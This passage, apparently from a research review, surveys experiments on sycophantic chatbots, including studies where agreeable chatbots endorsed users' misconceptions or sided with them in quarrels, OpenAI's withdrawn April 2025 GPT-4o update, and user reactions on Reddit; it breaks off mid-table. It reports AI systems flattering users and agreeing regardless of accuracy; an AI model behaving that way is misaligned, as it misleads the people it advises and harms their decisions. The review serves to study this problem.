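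Basoah and colleagues recommend that agents adjust their style to the occasion and that developers use feedback from speakers to improve how agents use a dialect. These changes would help with the complaints about exaggerated slang and with the view that African American English did not belong in the task, but they would not address the concern of the participant who cared who had programmed the agent. A more fluent imitation might bother that participant more, just as people often distrust a foreigner who speaks their language too much like a native.

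## How users rate a chatbot that agrees with them

Basoah's participants could see from the first line that an agent was using their group's speech. Agreement is harder to recognise as adaptation. A user who believes in his business plan expects even a candid adviser to approve of it, so he may never ask why the chatbot agreed.

In the experiments below, the researchers did not tell participants that chatbots tend to agree with users. Some participants probably knew anyway, since OpenAI had publicly withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic.

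### Agreement that users miss

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning to repair two programs. Each program trained a model to make a prediction, such as whether a person had a high income, and contained four errors that the researchers had planted. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. They used a different chatbot for each program, and nobody told them that the two behaved differently.

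Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, a hidden step checked the student's message for misconceptions. One chatbot then endorsed any misconceptions found, while the other tended to correct them. The researchers varied only agreement and did not set out to make either chatbot more flattering.

With the corrective chatbot, students closed on average 49 per cent of the gap between the faulty program's score and the fully repaired program's score. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and followed irrelevant or incorrect advice more often. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference.

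A student who wrongly thinks that his model is too simple can't independently tell that a chatbot shouldn't have agreed. He could judge by the results, but the two programs had different faults, so he could blame a poor score on a harder problem. The same difficulty arose in the earlier calculation, where a listener who was already certain of his own view learned almost nothing about his adviser from the adviser's agreement.

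The equal ratings are weaker evidence than the difference in performance. With 24 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large differences, so users may have slightly preferred one chatbot. The students may also have liked being agreed with but disliked their poor results, and these effects may have cancelled out in the average rating. Still, the study shows that a chatbot can do users considerable harm by agreeing with them, without much lowering their opinion of it.

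### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbot advice on matters such as a quarrel with a friend, where the user may never discover that the advice was bad. They defined sycophancy broadly to include affirming a user's actions and self-image as well as her stated opinions. A chatbot can therefore flatter a user while contradicting her, as when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and it replies that she did what was right for her. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

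The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person who posted was in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported the poster. Participants read either a reply that endorsed what they had done or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

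The table gives the estimated difference that a sycophantic reply made compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel, style varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
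| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants therefore thought better of the adviser that took their side, and its replies also influenced them. Those who had imagined a quarrel then wrote a message to the other person. Among participants who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

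In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although a chatbot had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated it higher on every measure, by more than a point for integrity. But the label made no significant difference to how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise.

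These experiments compare a chatbot that endorses the user with one that disapproves, so they can't show whether participants were rewarding agreement or punishing criticism. The researchers say they left out a neutral reply because participants often took such replies as implicit approval. If no reply is entirely neutral, the ingratiation penalty is hard to measure.

### Measuring agreement against something milder than criticism

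Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when appropriate. The "soft" sycophantic version looked for reasons the user might be right and raised concerns gently. The "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline had no special instructions.

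Tests without human participants confirmed that the versions differed. In one, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The objective version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the baseline 60 per cent, the soft version 45 per cent and the hard version 9 per cent.

Two hundred people then each discussed stricter moderation of social media, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one version of the chatbot. After statistical adjustment, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust on a five-point scale. Neither sycophantic version's ratings differed significantly from the baseline's.

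The hard version should have done worst if users disliked flattery in proportion to its amount, and better than the baseline if they simply enjoyed agreement. Neither happened, and a likely reason is that the baseline was itself agreeable. In a test of replies to personal questions, it validated the user 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the objective version and 94 per cent for both sycophantic ones. The baseline's average satisfaction rating was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a more agreeable version to do better. With about 50 people using each version, the study could also have missed a small difference in either direction.

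The researchers call the result an accuracy-approval gap, but users did not knowingly choose false answers over true ones. The factual questions and the policy discussions were separate tasks, and whether to adopt a four-day week is not a question of fact. The instructions changed tone and agreement together, so the objective version may also have lost respect because of how it phrased its objections. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on their own emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

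Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, came closer to isolating agreement. They gave their sycophantic and neutral chatbots the same instructions on tone. Because language models tend to affirm users without being asked, the researchers then removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one of their five studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. Users of the sycophantic one felt it gave them more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), more recognition of their strengths (0.73) and more certainty about what to do (0.39). They did not find its practical advice significantly better.

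These users preferred affirmation to impartiality even though the impartial alternative did not criticise them. The penalty for criticism therefore can't explain all of the reward for affirmation that Cheng and colleagues observed. Naveed and Fain's results are compatible with this if ratings rise as a chatbot goes from impartial to ordinarily agreeable and then level off.

### Praise and agreement together

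The students in the programming experiment received agreement without extra flattery. Agreement and flattery usually occur together, and Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested whether combining them changes how users respond. They separated stance (what the chatbot supports) from demeanour (how it talks). In their study, 224 people each discussed driverless cars with one of four agents built on GPT-4o.

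Every agent began with a neutral overview of the benefits and concerns, then asked for the participant's opinion. The adaptive agents then emphasised only the side the participant favoured, while the consistent agents continued to give both. Half of each kind were complimentary and used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!". The other half used a neutral, professional style without praise. The conversations took about six minutes on average.

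Participants then rated the agent's authenticity by saying how much they agreed that it felt artificial, seemed insincere and was pretending to please its users. The researchers reversed the scores, so a high number means the agent seemed genuine.

The probability rule suggests why praise might change what a user infers from agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere adviser agrees with a user 60 per cent of the time and praises him 30 per cent of the time, while one that only wants to please agrees 95 per cent of the time and praises him 90 per cent of the time. Agreement and praise are assumed to be independent for each adviser, and the user starts with a 0.5 probability that his adviser is sincere. The last column shows his estimate of that probability after the conversation.

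| Manner | Stance | Authenticity found (1 to 7) | Calculated probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | Adapts to the user | 3.55 | 0.17 |
| Complimentary | Stays balanced | 4.03 | 0.73 |
| Neutral | Adapts to the user | 4.09 | 0.82 |
| Neutral | Stays balanced | 3.71 | 0.98 |

In this calculation, agreement without praise is a good sign, because someone who wanted to please would probably have added a compliment, while agreement with praise is a bad sign. The experiment found the same order for three of the agents. Sun and Wang explain this similarly, arguing that people give a single friendly signal little thought, but suspect a strategy and draw on their persuasion knowledge when they see several together.

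That calculation doesn't explain how users rated the agent that neither praised nor agreed. It didn't appear to be trying to please them, yet they found it less authentic than two of the others. One reason may be that the questions included whether the agent felt artificial. A chatbot that recites advantages and disadvantages whatever the user says may well feel artificial without seeming insincere. Adapting to users also made them less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, and they may have found it easier to think well of an agent that didn't annoy them.

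The evidence for Sun and Wang's result is modest. Their test for whether the effect of agreement depends on manner was significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the published standard errors, neither the gap of 0.48 between the two complimentary agents nor the gap of 0.38 between the two neutral ones would be convincing alone. Participants also perceived little difference in manner, rating the complimentary agents 4.97 for warmth, praise and similar qualities and the neutral ones 4.81. Those qualities included politeness, which a neutral agent can also show, so the scale may have missed a difference that users felt.

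The experiment still allows a rare estimate of the ingratiation penalty, because it includes a neutral, balanced agent that neither complimented users nor adapted to their views. Users rated the complimentary agent that agreed with them as less authentic than the complimentary agent that stayed balanced. But the complimentary agent that agreed was not clearly seen as less authentic than the neutral, balanced agent, since it scored only 0.16 lower, well within the margin of error.

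The evidence on trust is less direct. Sun and Wang used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgment, in this case perceived authenticity. Through perceived authenticity, adapting to the user lowered trust when the agent was complimentary and raised it when the agent was neutral. Complimentary agents also gained trust because users felt more strongly that someone was there. A user may therefore find a flattering chatbot somewhat insincere and still trust it about as much as before.

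Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern in their experiment that varied style. Sycophancy raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral and machine-like, although the confidence interval only just excluded zero. Style did not change how much the reply influenced participants.

### What people distrust in a flattering reply

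In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a chatbot people recognise as sycophantic and how each relates to their opinion of it. In three studies, 877 participants read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers started with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups.

A chatbot instructed to agree and flatter scored higher on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement than one instructed to challenge the user. Uncritical agreement means that the chatbot supported the user's view without questioning their assumptions. Obsequiousness means that it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and "prioritized getting in A's good graces", where A is the user. Excitement means that it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation.

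The correlations below come from the second and third studies, in that order. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rose together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

| Rating of the chatbot | Obsequiousness | Uncritical agreement | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Social attraction | −0.20, −0.27 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.28, 0.31 |
| Intention to use it | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.29, 0.32 |
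| Quality of its information | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Empathy | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People who found the chatbot obsequious trusted it less, while uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. That near-zero correlation could hide a benefit of agreement, because people who rated the chatbot as more agreeable also tended to rate it as more obsequious, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.49. When obsequiousness is held constant using the standard formula for partial correlation, agreement has a small positive correlation with trust, about 0.19 in the second study and 0.23 in the third. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreement seemed more authentic when the agent didn't praise the user.

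The statements about obsequiousness include a judgment of motive. A rater who says that the chatbot was trying to get into someone's good graces is judging its motive, whereas one who says that it supported the person's viewpoint is only describing what it did. The scale therefore shows that people who think a chatbot is currying favour trust it less, but it can't show that compliments reduce trust. Existing distrust could also make people more likely to see flattery in what a chatbot writes.

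The raters were also reading other people's conversations, so people using the same chatbot themselves might have found it less obsequious or minded the obsequiousness less. The transcripts called the speakers only A and B, so some raters may have judged the chatbot as they would a person.

### Three weeks of agreement

Users have little chance to notice in one conversation that a chatbot habitually agrees with them. Over several weeks, they might tire of an agreeable chatbot, as Blau's dilemma of approval implies.

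Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. A control group had no chatbot conversations, and everyone else had 12 with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. These participants chose from topics in which the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a chatbot that agreed with them could be giving bad advice.

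Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice, but these ratings stayed level or declined slightly. By the end, they were nearly as likely to want personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

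Nothing in these ratings suggests that approval lost its value, as Blau predicted it would. However, the conditions made it hard for participants to notice that the chatbot habitually agreed with them. They discussed a variety of problems, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions, so it could not contradict something it had said a week before. They also never saw it support the friend on the other side of a quarrel. The researchers paid a bonus for finishing, which gave people who had tired of the chatbot a reason to continue, but dropout rates did not differ significantly between the versions.

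### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of these findings resemble the gap between how targets and observers judge human flattery. The chatbot's user is like the target, and someone reading a stranger's chat is like the observer. But none of the experiments covered here had users and onlookers judge the same conversation, so the comparison relies on studies with different topics and questions.

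Sun and Wang's participants fit this pattern less well, because they were users and still doubted the complimentary agent that agreed with them. Some of the 26 who voiced doubts called it a "yes man". They probably doubted it partly because they had seen it present both sides of the argument, then drop one as soon as it learned their opinion. The chatbots in the studies of personal advice had not stated an earlier position, so users had less to compare. However, the neutral agent that agreed also dropped one side, and it seemed more authentic for doing so. A change of position was therefore probably suspicious only when compliments came with it.

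The subject of the conversation also matters. Someone describing a quarrel wants to know whether he behaved well, and a favourable answer protects his opinion of himself. Chan and Sengupta found that flattery worked best on people who had just criticised themselves. Few people's self-respect depends on driverless cars, so a user discussing them has less reason to overlook that the agent is trying too hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because Naveed and Fain's topics were just as impersonal and users rated their most sycophantic version no lower than the baseline. But Naveed and Fain asked about respect, satisfaction and trust, whereas Sun and Wang's clearest result concerned authenticity.

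A chatbot's influence also varies with the subject. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a single conversation changed what participants thought of their own conduct. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions on policy, and Sun and Wang found no overall change of attitude towards driverless cars. People are probably less sure whether they wronged a friend than whether they approve of a four-day week. Agreement also seldom changes an opinion, since it supports the view the user already holds. It is more likely to affect the user's confidence, and Naveed and Fain found that confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version but in only 4 per cent with the baseline.

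Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each briefly discuss one personal situation with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, labelled only as models A, B and C. After trying all three, 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

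## What motives users see behind a chatbot's agreement

Most experiments on agreeable chatbots asked users how good the replies were, how much they trusted the chatbot and whether they would use it again. Researchers rarely asked why users thought the chatbot had agreed. Sun and Wang came close when they asked whether the chatbot seemed to be pretending to please. A high rating can come from a user who sees kindness, from one who sees a sales technique and doesn't mind it, or from one who has never wondered why the chatbot agreed.

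### Ability, effort and pressure in a trained model

The researchers in Quebec explained listeners' judgments by the speaker's ability and effort and the pressure on him. A chatbot is clearly able to write in almost any manner and argue for almost any position, so a user has no reason to think it agreed because it lacked the verbal ability to object.

A chatbot's effort is harder to see. An answer that agrees appears as quickly as one that objects, and the chatbot gives up neither ease nor identity by adapting, whereas the French Canadian with halting English may have given up both. In the earlier calculation, adapting was good evidence of goodwill because indifferent speakers seldom took the trouble. If adapting requires no effort or sacrifice, an indifferent speaker may do it as often as a well-meaning one, and then it is no evidence of goodwill.

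Whether a chatbot agrees under pressure is difficult to judge, because a user can see approval training either as something developers impose on the chatbot or as the source of its character. The argument for pressure is that the model has no say in its training, so its agreement resembles speaking Catalan because an employer requires it.

But a rule constrains someone who might otherwise behave differently. The employee can go back to Spanish when her shift ends, so it makes sense to ask what she would do without the rule. A user never sees a chatbot behave apart from the tendencies it acquired in training. People don't choose their upbringing either, yet we still call a man obsequious if his parents taught him to flatter. A user who reasons this way will conclude that the chatbot is agreeable by nature. He may like it for that, as people like an easygoing colleague, but he can't take its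 agreement as a sign of regard for him in particular.

Neither comparison is exact. Developers can change a chatbot's manner within days, which nobody can do to a person's character. They also steer it with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and users normally don't see. A system prompt is more like an order than training is, because the developer can delete it without changing the trained model.

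A user may also excuse the program and suspect the company that trained it, just as the waiter might wonder what the employer wants from him. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that the risk comes from the incentives and decisions of the corporations behind these tools, which influence more and more of daily life.

These views of training lead users to feel differently about the chatbot, but they shouldn't affect how much users rely on its agreement, just as with the affectionate aunt and the salesman.

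### Whether people see motives in AI at all

Some users may see no motive at all. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News?*, compared customers' reactions to offers from an AI agent and from a human. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from the AI. When it was better than expected, they responded more favourably to the human. The researchers found that customers saw weaker intentions behind the AI's offers, so they did not think the AI greedy when an offer was worse than expected or kind when it was better.

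Agreement is a kind of good news, so by this reasoning people should give a chatbot less credit for it than a friend. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since participants who thought a person had written a supportive reply trusted its author more than participants who thought an AI had written it. But the difference may reflect a general distrust of AI, because participants also rated critical replies higher when they were labeled as written by a person.

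Users give a chatbot less credit for good motives than they would give a person, but they also suspect it less of bad ones. Garvey and colleagues describe this lower suspicion as a blind spot and ask whether companies can ethically use AI to get customers to accept poor offers they would resist from a human. Users may similarly resist flattery less from a chatbot than from a salesman.

Users probably become less likely to overlook an AI's motives as it becomes more humanlike. Garvey and colleagues found that customers responded more favourably to a good offer from a robot with a face and a human body shape than to one from a more machinelike agent, because they saw stronger intentions behind the robot's offer. A chatbot has no body, but it converses like a person. If its manner is warm, users might therefore give it more credit for agreeing with them and also find it easier to imagine an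 ulterior motive. That would help explain why Sun and Wang's users doubted the agent that both praised them and took their side.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 299 people read about a bank that paid its executives according to profits and had appointed either an AI or a human to make sure it kept to ethical standards. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human's ulterior motives at 4.36 on average and the AI's at 3.02. They suspected the AI less, but still treated the question of its motives as meaningful.

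In another study, 601 people read about a similar appointment at a shoe company. The researchers told half of them that the agent, whether AI or human, had put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. The table shows how strongly participants suspected ulterior motives.

| What participants learned about the agent | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its record | 2.89 | 3.64 |
| It had put profit first | 4.84 | 5.34 |

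People were more suspicious of an AI with a bad record than of a human without one. They therefore seem to assume at first that AI has no ulterior motives, and to revise that assumption when they are given a reason to. For a chatbot, that reason might be learning how its makers trained it.

The study gave weaker support to the researchers' claim that people prefer an AI in this role because they are less suspicious of it. The researchers had predicted that the preference would disappear once participants knew that both agents had put profit first, but it hardly changed. Participants were slightly more willing to buy from the company that used the AI, by 0.32 points without this information and 0.30 with it, and neither difference was clearly significant on its own.

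Checking compliance also differs from advising a user. An executive who earns more when profits rise has an obvious reason to relax the rules that a program with no salary lacks. But approval training puts a chatbot closer to the executive's position, because developers have rewarded it for pleasing the people it advises. In the last study, 35 per cent of participants who considered an agent that applies existing rules mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives in their own words, compared with 18 per cent when the agent had to decide what was right. A user who asks a chatbot whether he wronged a friend wants the second kind of judgment, so he may be less ready to assume that the chatbot is impartial.

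### A chatbot with its own agenda

People who use a chatbot for weeks may see more intention in it than people who read a description of it. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and recruited 22 adults, with an average age of 24, to talk to it over about a month. Participants knew that Day was an AI but not that the researchers had given it goals. Day sometimes pursued one topic in depth and resisted attempts to drop it, and at other times said it was bored and changed the subject.

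Half of the 22 participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have an agenda of its own, largely because of how it asked questions. One felt pushed by a rapid series of them, and another was annoyed that it changed the subject every few answers. But 15 participants appreciated how Day matched their tone. One woman said Day had a mind of its own, explaining that ChatGPT just agreed with her and let her spiral, whereas Day had steered her to something else.

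These participants saw intentions mainly when Day did something they had not asked for. Jones and Davis would expect this, since an act that nearly everyone welcomes reveals little about the person behind it. Agreement and a matching tone can pass for ordinary good manners. If other users reason the same way, they will think a chatbot has a will of its own when it resists them but not when it goes along with them, although developers designed both behaviors. The study had no version of Day that simply agreed, so this comparison relies on what participants said about other chatbots.

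In a closing interview, Yun and colleagues showed participants excerpts from other people's conversations with Day, and some began to recognise patterns in what they had taken for personal responses. The researchers then revealed the psychological profile Day had kept of each participant and the goals it had been following. One woman decided that Day had been the mastermind of the conversation. Another participant said that people don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it. A third would rather not have known, because he would always be looking for the hooks.

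Eleven participants looked back more critically at moments when they thought Day had learned from them. Sixteen still gave it credit for responding to them, and participants kept saying that Day "wanted" depth or had decided to move on. They may have been using shorthand, as when people say a car doesn't want to start, or they may have been sincere. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults said they believed some AI systems were already sentient.

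### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can attribute a chatbot's agreement to its training only if they have heard of that training. Many had a chance to hear about it in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

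OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. The model had drifted toward replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" normally describes people who conceal what they think, so OpenAI was itself describing the model's replies in terms of motive.

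In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of the user, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's conditions for release didn't include a test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

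This account supports the view that sycophancy was a by-product of a badly weighted signal. It also gives some support to a less charitable reading, since OpenAI had noticed its testers' unease and released a model that customers liked. OpenAI has an interest in the first reading because it makes the company look careless rather than calculating.

Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that the episode was "a big story" and that several journalists had already contacted him about it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported the thumbs-up signal on the day OpenAI disclosed it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, rejected the company's talk of improving the model's personality and called the unearned praise manipulation.

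After a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them into a spiral, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* described sycophantic models as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. In 2026 the study by Cheng and colleagues renewed press coverage of the subject. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 March that few people want false information from a chatbot, but that they may enjoy, at least in the moment, one that makes them feel better about a bad choice.

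News coverage doesn't show how many users took in the explanation, and there seems to be no representative survey of how many people know that human ratings shape a chatbot's answers. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes an experiment in progress that asks participants how far they recognise a model's sycophancy. Raphaël Raux, one of the researchers, told LaMontagne that developers are not very open about how they adjust it. The results may not show whether users know the cause of sycophancy, since a person can notice flattery without knowing where it comes from.

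### What ChatGPT users thought the cause was

The best available evidence comes from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that OpenAI doesn't run. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched it for 73 terms associated with sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, by about 54,000 users. They read part of this material closely to identify themes, then counted keywords to estimate how common some themes were.

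Users offered four main kinds of explanation. The last column of the table compares each with a human case.

| Cause | Users' reasoning | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Raters score answers higher when they affirm the rater's views, and agreement is a side effect | An employee following a rule |
| Company strategy | OpenAI wants to keep people engaged, win subscribers and avoid liability | A shop that tells its staff to flatter customers |
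| Training data | The model learned from people, who value agreement above facts | Someone who grew up among flatterers |
| Users themselves | The chatbot reflects each user's tone and reasoning, or has learned from users who like affirmation | An acquaintance who has found out what we like to hear |

Only about 0.05 per cent of the discussion named training on human feedback as the cause, which is about 70 posts and comments if the figure is a share of all those collected. The study gives no comparable figures for the other three explanations, so they can't be ranked, although the researchers say many users suspected a deliberate business decision.

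The 0.05 per cent figure measures how often people mentioned the training, and more people knew of it than mentioned it. The keyword count could also have missed a user who complained that everyone's thumbs-up had turned ChatGPT into a flatterer. The search terms included "conversation", "letter" and "political", so the collection probably contains many comments unrelated to sycophancy, which would lower every percentage. On the other hand, Reddit's users are younger and more familiar with technology than the general public, so the general public is presumably even less likely to mention training on ratings.

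Some of those who blamed company strategy pointed to a published system prompt that told GPT-4o to match the user's tone and "vibe". The prompt is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the model to match users' style, but weaker evidence that the company wanted it to match their opinions, because an adviser can share someone's manner and still tell them they are wrong.

How users explain a chatbot's agreement can affect how they feel about advice they have already taken. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one person on the forum that a project would succeed. When people began saying that the people-pleasing was deliberate, the user lost that confidence, abandoned the project, and felt foolish for having trusted the chatbot. Believing that someone had planned the praise may have added humiliation to the disappointment.

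By the keyword estimate, 9.46 per cent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 9.96 per cent was positive. The estimate relies on a list that classes individual words as positive or negative, which is a crude guide to what a comment means, but the figures suggest that opinion on the forum was divided. In 1.29 per cent of the discussion, users said sycophancy had damaged their trust. One complained that ChatGPT answered every objection by telling him he was correct, although he knew he wasn't always.

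### Tests and countermeasures

Some users tested their suspicions. One who relied on ChatGPT for advice about a new company deliberately suggested bad ideas, and it supported them all. Repeating the test makes it much stronger. Suppose, with the same invented rates as before, that a user starts undecided about whether an adviser is candid or agrees with nearly everything. If the adviser endorses three bad ideas in a row, and its replies are independent, the probability that it is candid falls to 0.04. Three endorsements of good ideas would lower that probability only to 0.46.

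Other users pretended to be a different person, which gave them some idea of how the chatbot treats others even though its conversations are private. Some put the same request to a rival chatbot, or reworded a question and looked for contradictions. These tests can show that a chatbot agrees too readily, but not why it does.

The most common countermeasure Noshin and colleagues counted was giving the chatbot standing instructions, which came up in 7.97 per cent of the discussion. OpenAI had recommended this in April, when it also promised to let users choose among default personalities. One person told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently, and was satisfied with the result. Others asked it to point out their blind spots, or found that commands worked better than describing the personality they wanted.

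Instructions of this kind also make a chatbot's criticism harder to interpret. A user who has told a chatbot to criticise him should discount its criticism, as he would discount praise he had asked for, because his instruction explains it. If the chatbot now objects to good and bad plans alike, he learns as little from its objections as he did from its agreement. Neutral wording avoids this problem, because a chatbot that has no clue to what the user hopes or fears has less to converge on. One user, for example, stopped asking whether bananas had caused an allergic reaction and asked instead about the benefits and drawbacks of eating them.

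Some users learned to skip the compliments and read only the substance. Others switched chatbots. One who moved to xAI's Grok told it an offensive joke, and it replied that the joke was rude. The user was shocked but preferred the honest response. A few stopped having personal conversations with AI because they saw the flattery as manipulation.

### Users who valued the warmth

Many users didn't want chatbots' agreement fixed. Noshin and colleagues found people who said ChatGPT's affirmation had helped them recognise abuse, cope with self-criticism or get through a mental health crisis, and some said it had saved their lives. Those who valued it most were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation.

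Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale that asked people what they expect of AI in general. Respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But the users who defended ChatGPT's warmth were describing times when they needed encouragement more than an assessment.

Several of them compared the chatbot to a therapist. One cited the psychologist Carl Rogers, who held that therapists should offer clients "unconditional positive regard". The comparison suggests how a user could know about approval training and still feel supported. Clients know that a therapist is paid to listen and accepts every client in the same way, and they don't usually see this as ingratiation. But Rogers meant acceptance of the person, which is compatible with questioning a harmful plan, so a chatbot that also endorses the plan is not offering what he described.

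Two forum users disagreed about an article on a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce, although it only flattered her and never challenged her. This concerned one user. The other replied that outsiders didn't know what she had been going through and that the validation had done her good. The second user was also an onlooker, so people other than the recipient can see flattery as kindness.

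Users also object when warmth disappears. Noshin and colleagues mention that colder behaviour from ChatGPT drew complaints, though they don't say how many. Yun and colleagues describe earlier research on Replika, an AI companion app. Some users feel real grief when a company removes a companion's affectionate behaviour or starts charging for it, even though a change in company policy fully explains the loss.

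## What changes when users are told that a chatbot is built to please

The few people on r/ChatGPT who blamed the chatbot's flattery on training with ratings had read about it or worked it out themselves. Researchers can instead give some users a warning or a lesson and compare them with users who received neither. One early experiment like this was done long before anyone trained a language model on human approval.

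In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer, and each received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback from it. The flattered participants knew that the compliments did not depend on how well they had done. They still reported a better mood than participants given generic feedback, and thought better of their own performance, the interaction and the computer. Their answers resembled those of people who had received sincere praise.

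A compliment given however good the work is has a ratio of 1 under the probability rule, so it gives no reason to change one's mind. The praise nevertheless seems to have raised participants' opinion of their own work and of the computer. Du and colleagues link such results to the idea that people respond to computers as social actors without thinking about it.

These participants knew the praise was arbitrary, which is different from knowing that somebody designed it to please. An arbitrary compliment has no motive behind it, so they had reason to discount the praise but not to be suspicious of it. The groups were also small, with about 14 people each if they were equal. The experiment did compare people who received empty praise with people who received none, which is the comparison needed to detect an ingratiation penalty, and no penalty appeared.

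### A warning above the chat

The largest test with a modern chatbot is the warning label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They showed people four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and kept only those who had been through something very similar. Participants discussed their own dispute with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, to use a polite and empathic tone, and not to suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the user asked about one.

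The analysis covered 2,610 people, who all used the same sycophantic chatbot. Only the banner above the chat differed, and it stayed in place throughout the conversation.

| Condition | Wording of the banner |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
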